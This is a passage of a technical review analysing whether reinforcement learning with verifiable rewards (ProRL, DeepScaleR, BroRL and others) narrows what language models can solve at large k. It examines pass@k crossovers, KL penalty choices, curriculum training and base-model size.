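| Dice probabilities | 0 | 18.0 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 | never, both reach 100% |
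| Transforming rows of digits | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2,048 | 57.0 | 68.0 | not by k = 2,048 |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0 | 88.1 | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100 | not by k = 4,096 |
| Boxnet, a planning task | 2.4 | 9.7 | 16,384 | 34.5 | 49.2 | not by k = 16,384 |

On the three tasks with a crossover, ProRL gains almost nothing from more than eight attempts. In leg counting, it solves 28% of questions with one attempt and 30% with two, and the next thousand attempts add nothing. The base model keeps improving with more attempts and eventually overtakes ProRL. Scores on this task mostly move in steps of 2 points, which suggests it has about 50 questions. ProRL's final deficit of 10 points would then be about five questions.

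On nine of the 15 tasks, both models eventually reach 100%, so the base model catches up with ProRL but can't overtake it. RLVR can still greatly reduce the number of attempts needed on such tasks. On the dice questions, ProRL reaches 100% at k = 32, while the base model needs 8,192 attempts.

ProRL keeps its lead on the last three tasks in the table, but the base model narrows the gap on two of them. On the rows of digits, the lead shrinks from 30 points at k = 32 to 11 points at k = 2,048. On graph colouring with 20 vertices, the base model climbs from 41% at k = 1,024 to 90% at k = 4,096. On Boxnet, ProRL's lead stays between about 11 and 15 points from k = 4 to k = 16,384.

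Part of this lead may come from the answer format. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym and usually followed its format, while the base model often didn't. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and added rules to recover badly formatted answers, such as repairing the structured lists that Boxnet requires. These rules may not recover every correct plan.

They also suggest that training makes a model better at combining steps it could already do separately. A moderate improvement in each step can make a long task feasible. If a plan has 30 steps and the base model gets each right 60% of the time, it would complete the whole plan about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training raised the success rate per step to 90%, it would succeed in about 4% of attempts.

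### Gains and losses on other benchmarks

The results are less favourable outside Reasoning Gym. Wu and colleagues counted which of 3,404 questions each model solved at least once, using up to 8,192 attempts in mathematics and 2,048 on other subjects. They compared both versions of ProRL with the same base model:

| ProRL version and subject | Both solve | Only ProRL solves | Only base solves | D at the largest k, points |
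|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, mathematics | 1,355 | 5 | 56 | −3.3 |
| v2, mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | −3.4 |
| v1, other subjects | 1,045 | 31 | 107 | −4.1 |
| v2, other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | −4.0 |

Both versions lose several times as many questions as they gain, a difference too large to be due to chance. Across all subjects, v2 gains 12 more questions than v1 and loses 12 more, so the set of questions the model can solve differs between versions, but the net loss is 127 for each.

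The crossover could have moved even if the net losses at the largest k are equal. The two versions also differ in more than training length. For example, ProRL v2 scales advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, while GRPO uses the standard deviation of each group.

Lucky answers may account for some of the losses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would almost certainly hit the right one in 8,192 attempts. But only 7 of v1's 56 losses in mathematics come from AIME, while 48 come from OlympiadBench and Minerva, whose answers aren't limited to that range. Another 26 losses come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Extra attempts there are mostly guesses, so a model with less varied answers can get fewer questions right without reasoning any worse.

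ProRL's answers became less varied despite the measures meant to prevent this. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question on five mathematics benchmarks. ProRL's token choices had higher average entropy than the base model's (0.52 compared with 0.44), but its final answers had much lower entropy (0.66 compared with 1.30). High token entropy in a long run therefore doesn't guarantee that pass@k will stay high at large k.

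Training also made some good solutions less likely and others more likely. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that a model gives each token. On OlympiadBench problems that neither model solved, perplexity rose from 6.0 under the base model to 9.6 under ProRL, so the average token probability fell from about 17% to 10%. On the few problems that only ProRL solved, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38.

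These losses don't simply grow with training length, and the training recipe seems to matter at least as much. Wu and colleagues trained a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters for only 300 steps using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Its pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7%, as it lost 61 problems and gained 5. ProRL v1, which trained for far longer, lost 26 and gained 3 on the same benchmark. The comparison is rough because ProRL had 8,192 attempts per problem and the shorter run had only 256.

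The short run also shows that a recovery in pass@k can be temporary. On Minerva, pass@256 dropped from 62.5% to 59.9% by step 60, rose to 62.9% at step 120, and ended at 58.5%. The step-120 checkpoint alone would have been a poor guide to the final score.

### DeepScaleR and ProRL on competition mathematics

The counts above show that ProRL eventually falls behind its base model, but they don't show the k at which this happens. Yang's evaluation on 1,060 competition problems, with a 32k-token limit, locates the crossover for ProRL-1.5B and for DeepScaleR-1.5B, which started from the same base model and was trained on mathematics.

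| | DeepScaleR-1.5B | ProRL-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 (base model: 60%) | 68% | 72% |
| Gain at k = 1, points | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| Loss at k = 128, points | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Estimated crossover | k = 22 | k = 25 |
| Interval for the first loss | 11 to 61 | 12 to 63 |
| Answers cut off (base model: 7.8%) | 0.7% | 0.03% |

Both crossovers pass Yang's test. ProRL's gain at k = 1 is 1.5 times DeepScaleR's, but its crossover isn't detectably later, though the intervals are too wide to rule out a real difference.

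In the point estimates, ProRL's lead over DeepScaleR shrinks from 3.8 points at k = 1 to about 0.15 points at k = 25, a difference of one or two problems out of 1,060. At k = 25, ProRL is also level with the base model. ProRL's additional training seems to have helped mainly on problems that DeepScaleR could also solve within 25 attempts.

An earlier evaluation with a 16k-token limit gave a different but less reliable result. On 1,000 other problems, Yang estimated crossovers at k = 27 for DeepScaleR and k = 56 for ProRL, which would suggest that the larger gain roughly doubled the k at which the crossover occurs. Neither crossover passed the test, and the tighter limit cut off more of the base model's answers.

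Comparing ProRL with DeepScaleR doesn't isolate the effect of training length. It is unclear which version of ProRL Yang tested, and the two models' step counts are directly comparable only if both used the same batch size. ProRL also trained on five kinds of task, discarded groups of responses that gave no training signal, and reset its reference model. Any of these could have moved the crossover in either direction.

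### Training beyond 3,000 steps

Even ProRL v2 eventually stopped improving. Liu and colleagues continued its training twice, once with the original 16 answers per problem and once with 512. They call the second method BroRL, for "broad" reinforcement learning. The table gives the average benchmark scores and the number of sampled answers in millions.

| Answers per problem | Extra steps | Answers sampled | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
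|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | | | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 4.4 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 10.4 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 11.2 | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 20.0 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 16 answers per problem, the mathematics score barely changed and the Reasoning Gym score rose and then fell back. With 512, all three scores kept rising, and they were higher than with 16 after a similar number of sampled answers. The plateau at 3,000 steps therefore depended partly on the training recipe. The differences are small, though, with BroRL ahead by 0.33 percentage points at k = 1 in a paired test on over 10,000 problem instances with equal training time.

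Liu and colleagues explain the improvement with a model of one update to a single token choice. They divide the change in the total probability of correct tokens into three terms. Two of them come from sampled tokens and can never be negative. The third comes from tokens missing from the sample and is proportional to

S × (Q⁺U⁻ − Q⁻U⁺).

Q⁺ and Q⁻ are the total probabilities of correct and incorrect tokens. U⁺ and U⁻ are the sums of the squared probabilities of the correct and incorrect tokens missing from the sample. S is the sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, each weighted by the token's probability. When S is positive, the update pushes down every token missing from the sample, which does harm if the missing correct tokens are concentrated enough.

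When the model samples N times, a token with probability p adds p²(1−p)^N to U⁺ or U⁻ on average. If p is 1%, raising N from 16 to 512 reduces the chance of never sampling the token from 85% to 0.6%. In simulations with 10,000 correct tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000, no correct token lost probability when N was large enough.

Much rarer solutions get little of this protection. A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would still be missing from 95% of groups of 512, although a base model with 8,192 attempts would find it more than half the time. The analysis also leaves out how an update on one problem can reduce performance on another.

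BroRL's results can't show how the crossover moved because they compare single-attempt success, and a gain of about one point at k = 1 is compatible with the crossover moving in either direction. Wider sampling may well preserve more rare solutions, but testing that would require measuring pass@k at k in the hundreds or thousands for both continuations.

### Whether sustained training adds ability

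Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) separate better reasoning from better formatting in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, and scored its answers both with and without the required format. Early in training, the model mostly learned the format. They then restarted from an apparent plateau and trained for another 2,000 steps. Accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the longer run seems to have improved the model's mathematics too. The reported percentages fit a test set of 120 problems, which would mean the model solved only 13 more problems than before.

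Higher accuracy at k = 1 still doesn't show that the RL-trained model can solve problems its base model can't. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Du and colleagues picked 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, and that the RL-trained model got right. The base model solved 23.5% of them with one sampled attempt, 78% with eight and all 29 with 64. These are primary-school problems with short numerical answers, so the result may not carry over to harder ones.

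Curriculum training has produced clearer gains at large k. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in three rounds. Each round had the same steps:

1. Sample up to 256 answers per problem and grade its difficulty by how many attempts the model needs before its first success.
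2. Choose ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts, and ten that it fails to solve in 256. Fine-tune the model on solutions to these problems from a teacher.
3. Run GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, then measure the difficulty again for the next round.

The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The curriculum also raised pass@1 for every model, so on average the models trained with it beat the base models at both ends of the measured range, k = 1 and k = 256.

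This is weak evidence for longer RLVR on its own because the teacher's solutions came from outside the model, whereas ordinary RLVR can only reward answers that the model has sampled. There were only twenty solutions per round, but the teacher was told to reflect on its work and try several approaches, and a model might adopt those habits on other problems too.

Other evidence suggests that training on written solutions can raise pass@k at large k. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO. On Minerva, fine-tuning raised pass@256 from 63.2% to 66.9%, while DAPO lowered it to 55.2%, even though DAPO did better at k = 1. Across six benchmarks, fine-tuning never reduced pass@256, while DAPO reduced it on four. Much of the gain at large k from Cai and colleagues' method may therefore come from the teacher, with GRPO making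 the new solutions more reliable.

### Task novelty or training length

Supporters of ProRL argue that crossovers appear mainly in fields where the base model is already well trained, and that RLVR can add much more elsewhere. The Reasoning Gym results partly support them. All the results in the puzzle table come from one trained model, so the number of training steps is the same for every task. Yet the base model overtakes the trained model by k = 16 on computing powers and still hasn't done so at k = 16,384 on Boxnet, a thousandfold difference in k. On competition mathematics, the estimated crossovers of DeepScaleR and ProRL differ by only three attempts.

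Differences between tasks can therefore matter far more than differences between training runs. Among the three puzzle tasks with a crossover, the crossover also comes at a larger k when the base model's single-attempt success rate is lower. That rate is 46.5% for powers, 14% for family relationships and 4% for leg counting. A base model that rarely succeeds needs more attempts to catch up, so this ordering would be likely even if novelty had no effect of its own.

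Low initial success also doesn't prevent a crossover. The base model starts at 4% on leg counting and 2.4% on Boxnet, but overtakes ProRL only on leg counting. This may be because a Boxnet plan needs many steps in a fixed format, which leaves a lot of room for training to make execution more reliable. In leg counting, ProRL settled on wrong answers for 70% of the questions and hardly varied them afterwards.

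Training length probably still matters on unfamiliar tasks, because a model needs time to learn them. GURU-7B was trained on six kinds of task, and its pass@k at large k fell during the first 160 steps, then slowly recovered some of the loss. ProRL also trained on many kinds of task, for much longer. But neither project trained an otherwise identical model for as long on familiar problems alone, so the separate effects of training length and task novelty remain unknown.

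## Experiments that add, weaken or remove the KL penalty

ProRL trained with a KL penalty, while Yue and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues left it out of their main runs. Crossovers appeared in both groups, but the runs differ in so many other ways that comparing them shows little about the penalty's effect. Isolating that effect requires runs that use the same base model and differ only in the penalty's coefficient, λ.

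The penalty discourages the model from moving away from the base model, so many researchers expect it to preserve the variety of the base model's answers. If more rare solutions survive, the trained model should do better at large k and the crossover should move to a larger k. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) formalizes this expectation by proving that, for any λ above zero, the optimal model gives some probability to every answer the base model can produce. It concludes that the penalty prevents collapse.

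However, a correct answer can keep some probability and still be too rare to matter. If its probability falls from 1% to one in a billion, 256 attempts will almost never find it. The exact optimum never makes correct answers rarer in this way, but real runs stop far short of it. The optimum therefore doesn't settle whether the penalty helps in an unfinished run, and the few direct experiments disagree.

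### Two tests with small coefficients

Yue and colleagues left out the penalty so that it wouldn't constrain learning, then added it to GRPO in a separate test with λ = 0.001. The penalised model had a similar pass@1 to the model trained without the penalty but, contrary to expectation, a much lower pass@128.

The KL penalty probably moved the crossover to a smaller k. In the main run, which had no penalty, the straight-line estimate on the Omni-MATH test problems put the crossover at about k = 190 after 150 steps. If the unpenalised model in this test crossed at a similar k, a much lower pass@128 would probably put the penalised model behind the base model by k = 128.

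Yue and colleagues compare single runs, which is always a reason for doubt, and they give no step count for the penalised run. If the penalty slowed learning and they trained that run longer to reach the same pass@1, the extra updates could explain its lower pass@k at large k.

With such a small λ, a large effect in either direction is surprising. The penalty on an answer is λ times the logarithm of how much more likely training has made it. For an answer that has become 10,000 times more likely, the logarithm is 9.2 and the penalty is about 0.009, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The penalty matters more on problems where every answer in a group is wrong, because it is then the only training signal.

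Yang's runs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B give a more precise test. Three of the four GRPO runs used λ = 0.001, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 answers, and the fourth used λ = 0.0001 with groups of 4. All four trained for 100 updates on a pool of 8,000 problems. The supervised fine-tuning run trained for 132 updates on the 1,405 problems in the pool that had written solutions.

Yang sampled 4,096 answers per model for only 700 of the 3,000 test problems, those on which at least one model had eight or fewer successes in 256 attempts. The other problems were easy enough for every model that they have almost no effect on D(k) beyond k = 256.

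| Training | λ | Crossover | Interval for the first loss | D(4,096), points | 95% band at k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 0.001 | k = 214 | 103 or more | −0.33 | −0.97 to +0.30 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 0.0001 | k = 216 | 103 or more | −0.47 | −1.10 to +0.17 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.001 | k = 178 | 95 to 791 | −0.57 | −1.22 to +0.09 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 0.001 | k = 234 | 114 or more | −0.53 | −1.21 to +0.14 |
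| Supervised fine-tuning | none | none up to 4,096 | 4,097 or more | +0.80 | +0.23 to +1.37 |

With groups of four, making the KL penalty weight λ ten times smaller moved the estimated crossover from k = 214 to k = 216. At k = 4,096, the two trained models solved 10 and 14 fewer problems than the base model, out of 3,000. The penalty also had little effect on how steeply the trained model's success rate rose with the base model's.

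This is good evidence that reducing λ from 0.001 to 0.0001 makes little difference in a short run, but it doesn't show the penalty is irrelevant. Both coefficients are very small, and no run used λ = 0. The intervals for the first loss start at k = 103 and have no upper end, so even a twofold shift in the crossover could have gone unnoticed. DeepScaleR and ProRL also trained for 17 to 30 times as many steps as these runs, which gave them much more time to drift from the base model.

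The fine-tuned model stayed ahead of the base model throughout, but it doesn't test the penalty either, because it learned from solutions written by others. At k = 1 it improved by 12 points, compared with 23 for GRPO with groups of eight. It gave an average of 8.6 different final answers per problem, about twice as many as the GRPO models.

### Reverse and forward KL

The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's answers. The forward KL divergence swaps the two models, so it averages log(reference probability / trained probability) over the reference model's answers.

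To see why this matters for rare solutions, suppose a problem has two possible answers and the base model gives the correct one 1% of the time. The table shows both divergences for several success rates after training. The last two columns show how fast each divergence changes with the log-odds of success, which measures how strongly that penalty pulls the success rate back towards 1%.

| Success rate after training | Pass@256 | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Pull under reverse KL | Pull under forward KL |
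|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 2.09 | 0.86 | 1.20 | 0.59 |
| 1% (unchanged) | 92% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 23% | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.0023 | 0.0090 |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.0005 | 0.0099 |
| 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 |

Raising the success rate from 1% to 60% produces a reverse KL of 2.09. Lowering it from 1% to 0 produces only about 0.01, roughly 1/200 as much. The reverse KL penalty therefore discourages a large improvement on a hard problem far more than it discourages losing the correct answer.

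The reverse KL penalty's pull also weakens as the correct answer gets rarer, because the trained model hardly ever samples it. Under forward KL, the pull approaches 0.01 as the success rate approaches zero, and the divergence grows without limit.

At λ = 0.001, losing the answer completely would incur a reverse KL penalty of about 0.00001 and lower the expected reward by 0.01, a thousand times as much. If training never samples a rare answer, the reward won't keep the model from losing it, and a penalty this small adds little protection.

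### Where the samples come from

The two penalties are less distinct in practice. GRPO usually estimates the reverse KL as r − 1 − log r, where r is an answer's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that many training frameworks favour this estimator, which is never negative and averages to the true KL.

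But an estimator with the correct average can still give the wrong gradient on average. GRPO differentiates the formula at each sampled answer, which multiplies the gradient of that answer's log-probability by 1 − r. The average of this product over the trained model's answers is the gradient of the forward KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) therefore note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that GRPO may have estimated the forward KL by accident.

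GRPO may protect rare answers less well than the forward KL column suggests. If a correct answer has fallen from 1% to 0.01%, r is 100, and the estimator strongly raises the answer's probability when it is sampled. But the trained model produces the answer only once in about 10,000 attempts, and a run could easily finish before that happens. The base model still produces it once in about 100 attempts, so a method that samples from the base model is much more likely to detect the loss.

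### The best possible model under each penalty

If training reached the exact optimum, neither penalty would produce a crossover. Under reverse KL, the log-odds of success rise by 1/λ on every problem. For forward KL, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum gives each answer the probability

λ × base probability / (Λ − reward),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. A correct answer has a higher reward and therefore a smaller denominator, so correct answers gain relative to wrong ones and the success rate rises. With λ = 0.2, for example, a base success rate of 1% rises to 60% under reverse KL and to about 80% under forward KL.

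In the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper, "collapse" means a loss of variety among good answers. Under either penalty and at any λ, two correct answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the base model. If the base model uses one correct method in 15% of attempts and another in 1%, a model that always succeeds would use them in about 94% and 6% of attempts, so both become more common but the ratio stays at 15 to 1.

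This matters for tasks that need several different solutions, but it can't produce a crossover by itself, because pass@k counts a problem as solved no matter which correct answer appears.

λ matters greatly when rewards differ. If two answers are equally likely under the base model and one earns 0.1 more reward, that answer is about 10⁴³ times more likely than the other at the reverse KL optimum with λ = 0.001. A small bonus for formatting or brevity could therefore eliminate almost all correct answers that lack it.

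GX-Chen and colleagues use this sensitivity to restore variety by giving rarer good answers a slightly higher reward. In the example with two correct methods, an extra reward of 0.0027 for the rare one would make the two equally likely at λ = 0.001. They report that this improved the quality and diversity of outputs from language models and from models that generate chemical structures.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also changes the reward, dividing it by the probability of the outcome. It argues that maximising the average reward causes collapse, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this effect and needs careful tuning.

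### Replacing the reverse penalty

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested whether other divergences preserve pass@k better than reverse KL. They trained the instruction-tuned model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries. They compared their own method, which uses forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, with a run that used reverse KL and with penalty-free runs of GRPO and its variant DAPO. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the original and trained models' KL divergences from the midpoint between them.

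Their method changes both the penalty and the problems it applies to. Before training, they sampled eight answers per problem from the base model and set aside the 2,248 problems, out of 8,958, that it solved at least six times. Training on these problems used no reward, only the divergence, calculated on a correct answer that the base model had written earlier. With forward KL, this amounts to supervised training on the base model's own correct solutions. The other problems used the ordinary reward with no penalty.

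The next table gives results in per cent on Bird, the benchmark that matches the training task. The greedy score comes from always choosing the most likely next token and is a rough substitute for pass@1. The last column shows where the crossover must lie if the curves cross once.

| Training | Greedy | Pass@8 | Pass@16 | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 68.8 | 75.0 | |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 66.2 | 67.7 | by k = 8 |
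| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 67.2 | 69.0 | by k = 8 |
| Reverse KL, λ = 0.01 | 60.0 | 69.8 | 71.8 | between 8 and 16 |
| Forward KL on easy problems | 60.4 | 70.1 | 71.6 | between 8 and 16 |
| Jensen–Shannon on easy problems, weight 0.01 | 59.8 | 66.7 | 68.1 | by k = 8 |
| Same, weight 0.05 | 61.3 | 69.5 | 70.9 | between 8 and 16 |
| Same, weight 0.2 | 62.8 | 70.5 | 72.4 | between 8 and 16 |
| Jensen–Shannon on all problems | 57.4 | 73.1 | 76.6 | above 16, if any |

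In this experiment, the usual reverse KL penalty moved the crossover to a larger k. Both models trained without a penalty were behind the base model at k = 8. The model trained with reverse KL was 1.0 points ahead of the base model at k = 8 and 3.2 points behind at k = 16. Forward KL gave almost the same result, so these figures don't show that it delays the crossover more than reverse KL does on the training task.

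Increasing the weight of the Jensen–Shannon term also moved the crossover to a larger k. At k = 8, the model scored 2.1 points below the base with a weight of 0.01 and 1.7 points above it with a weight of 0.2. Its greedy score was also higher at 0.2. The lowest weight is nearly a control for problem selection, because the easy problems then contribute almost nothing to training. At that weight, the model did no better than DAPO on Bird, so the gains at higher weights probably come from the divergence term rather than from problem selection.

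Applying the Jensen–Shannon term to every problem kept the model ahead of the base even at k = 16, but the greedy score fell to 57.4%, below that of GRPO. A stronger reverse KL penalty also held back learning, and at λ above 0.02 the model no longer learned better than DAPO.

On Bird, GRPO and DAPO levelled off at around 75% at k = 256, a score the base model reached at k = 16. On Spider, a set of SQL tasks that differ more from the training data, every method in the table trailed the base model at k = 8. Reverse KL trailed by 11.9 points, GRPO by 11.4 and forward KL by 6.4.

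### Results outside the training task

When Li and colleagues tested the SQL-trained models on mathematics, those trained with the reverse-KL penalty did worse. They also trained Llama and Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly on mathematics. The table gives average pass@k (%) over several mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64 depending on the benchmark.

| Training | Llama, trained on SQL | Llama, trained on mathematics | Qwen, trained on mathematics |
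|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.4 | 55.1 | 65.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 52.4 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Reverse KL | 48.5 | 49.6 | 68.0 |
| Forward KL on easy problems | 61.0 | 54.4 | 70.4 |
| Jensen–Shannon on easy problems | 60.2 | 54.2 | 70.7 |

Compared with GRPO, reverse KL lowered the average by 3.9 and 2.2 points for the two Llama models and raised it by 0.3 points for Qwen. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon gave higher averages than GRPO for all three models, roughly preserving the base model's performance with Llama and exceeding it with Qwen.

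Li and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to reverse KL making the model focus too narrowly on the training data. Their results are consistent with this but don't show why a small penalty should be worse than none. The penalty is also limited to answers to the training problems, so it doesn't directly protect mathematical solutions while the model trains on SQL.

Some of the differences are also very uncertain. With Qwen, reverse KL raised pass@64 on AIME 2024 by about 10 points over GRPO and lowered it on AIME 2025 by 10 points. Each difference amounts to three problems out of 30, and the two cancel out. The averages also combine different values of k, so they can't be used to locate a crossover.

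Other experiments disagree about which direction of KL works better. On mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL did better, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices too random. Its method uses the divergence to decide how much credit each token gets, so it differs from an ordinary penalty.

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found a clear advantage for forward KL, but measured the divergence from a modified copy of the current model instead of the base model. The penalty discourages the model from discarding tokens that are plausible under the copy, without forcing it to match the copy exactly. This may keep more tokens available during training, but it doesn't keep the model close to the base model.

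Whether forward KL preserves variety also depends on which distribution the model is trying to cover. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the forward KL from a new target, can pull probability away from the model's older abilities. Forward KL from the base model works differently because the trained model has to cover those older abilities too.

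### What to hold equal

A comparison of runs with and without a penalty depends on which checkpoints the researcher chooses. They might have the same number of steps, the same pass@1 or the same distance from the base model. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions, as in this invented example:

| Run | Steps | Pass@1 | Reverse KL from the base | k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100 | 36% | 4 | 150 |
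| No penalty | 200 | 40% | 8 | 100 |
| No penalty | 300 | 42% | 12 | 60 |
| With penalty | 300 | 40% | 4 | 100 |

The KL penalty seems to raise the crossover from k = 60 to k = 100 when runs are compared after 300 steps. It has no effect when they are compared at the same pass@1 of 40%, and it seems to lower the crossover from k = 150 to k = 100 when they are compared at the same distance of 4.

When models trained with and without a KL penalty are compared at equal steps, slower learning can look like better preservation of the base model's abilities. In Yue and colleagues' main run, the straight-line estimate of the crossover on the test problems fell from about k = 190 at step 150 to about k = 125 at step 300. If a penalty only halved the speed of training, the penalised model's crossover would still be at about k = 190 at step 300. Stopping the original run at step 150 would give the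 same result with half the training.

This possibility has a precedent in reinforcement learning with learned reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that a KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early.

Matching pass@1 removes this issue and shows whether the penalty preserves more breadth for the same improvement. However, the penalised run may have needed more updates, and each update can affect other problems. It may also have reached the same average by improving on different problems. Comparing several checkpoints from each run would show whether the penalty changes k* at a given pass@1, or only how quickly the two change during training.

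Equal distance from the base model is harder to interpret because very different changes can produce the same reverse KL. In the two-answer example, raising the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 60% on one problem produces about as much divergence as losing the correct answer on 200 problems where it also started at 1%. Two models can therefore be equally far from the base model while one has lost many more rare solutions.

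The direct tests differ in how they match the runs they compare. Yang compared the two values of λ after the same number of updates and found almost no difference. Yue and colleagues compared models with similar pass@1 and found a lower pass@128 with the penalty. In Li and colleagues' SQL experiment, DAPO and the run with a reverse KL penalty happened to have the same greedy score of 60.0%, and the run with the penalty scored 2.6 points higher at k = 8 and 2.8 points higher at k = 16.

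The last two results show opposite effects, even though both compare models of similar accuracy. Li and colleagues used a coefficient ten times larger, an instruction-tuned base model and a different task, and measured pass@k at much smaller k. Any of these differences, or variation between individual runs, could explain the disagreement.

The value of λ alone doesn't show how closely a KL penalty holds a model to its base. ProRL reset its reference model, so its penalty held the trained model less closely to the base than the same λ would with a fixed reference.

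## Comparisons across base model sizes

A comparison across sizes has no shared base curve, because a larger base model changes both pass@k curves. Suppose a small base model and its RL-trained version both solve 80% of problems at k = 25, where their curves cross. If a larger base model solves 90% at k = 25 and its trained version solves 89%, the crossover k* has moved to a smaller k, even though both larger models solve more problems at k = 25 than the smaller ones. If the larger trained model solves 91% instead, k* has moved to a larger k. When each pair of curves crosses only once, the direction depends on whether the base or the trained model gains more from the extra size at the old k*.

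A larger base model could move the crossover in either direction. It succeeds more often on hard problems, so training has more correct answers to reinforce. If its success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 5%, the chance that a group of eight answers contains a correct one rises from 8% to 34%. Training should then lose fewer rare solutions, which would move the crossover to a larger k. But the higher success rate also helps the base model catch up at a smaller k. It needs 69 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem at a success rate of 1%, and only 14 at 5%.

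### One recipe at three sizes

The SimpleRL-Zoo models come closest to a controlled size series. They include versions of the pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems using a reward based only on correctness. Yue and colleagues used these models in their original comparison and reported that the base model overtook the trained one at every size as k increased.

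Yang measured the same models again on 1,000 problems, half from MATH-500 and half from DeepScaleR's training data, with 128 answers per problem and a limit of 8k tokens.

| Base model | D(1), points | D(128), points | Estimated crossover | Interval for the first loss | Base answers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.5 | −2.5 | k = 25 | 13 to 114 | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +14.3 | −1.7 | k = 34 | 14 or more | 1.4% |
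| Qwen2.5-32B | +14.8 | −2.1 | k = 34 | 16 or more | 1.1% |

The estimated crossover rises slightly between 7 and 14 billion parameters, then stays flat. Even that rise is doubtful, since the 7B crossover is k = 28 in another table in Yang's paper. The losses at k = 128 differ by less than a point, and the standard error is about one point, judging by the width of Yang's band for the 7B model. The gains at k = 1 are also almost equal, so unequal improvement doesn't complicate the comparison.

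These results are compatible with a crossover that doesn't depend on model size, but they don't rule out a large shift in either direction. The intervals are consistent with crossovers at k = 15 for the 7B model and k = 150 for the 32B model, but also with crossovers at k = 100 and k = 20.

A more sensitive test would subtract the 7B pair's D(k) from the 32B pair's and put a band around the difference, much like the test for two checkpoints of one run. The 7B pair's D(k) is zero at its own crossover, so the sign of the difference at that k shows which way the crossover moved. The test doesn't require sampling new answers, because Yang has released the success counts for every problem.

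Yang's fits of the slope-and-shift model suggest why the crossover might stay in place:

| Base model | Slope β | Shift γ | γ/(β−1) | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | 2.64 | 2.6 | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.19 | 2.98 | 2.5 | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.30 | 3.55 | 2.7 | 6.1% |

The larger models have a steeper slope and a larger shift, which nearly cancel, so the ratio that mainly determines the crossover hardly changes. The exact values are unreliable because fits to a single curve exaggerate the slope and the confidence intervals for the three slopes overlap.

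Among problems with the same base success rate, the trained model's success rate also varies by a similar amount at all three sizes, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points at 7B and 16 at 14B and 32B. When Yang replaced the trained success rates of these equally hard problems with their average, all three crossovers disappeared. Training seems to make the model fail some problems and improve on equally hard ones in much the same way at each size.

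The choice of model family may matter more than size. The same recipe applied to Llama-3.1-8B gave an estimated crossover at k = 74, about three times the value for the similarly sized Qwen model. The interval starts at k = 30 and has no upper bound, so chance could explain this difference too. Still, a later crossover would make sense because the Llama base model is weaker and needs more attempts to catch up with the RL-trained model. For this reason, Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 answers per problem from Llama on OlympiadBench, compared with 128 from the Qwen models.

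### Why the 1.5B model does not cross

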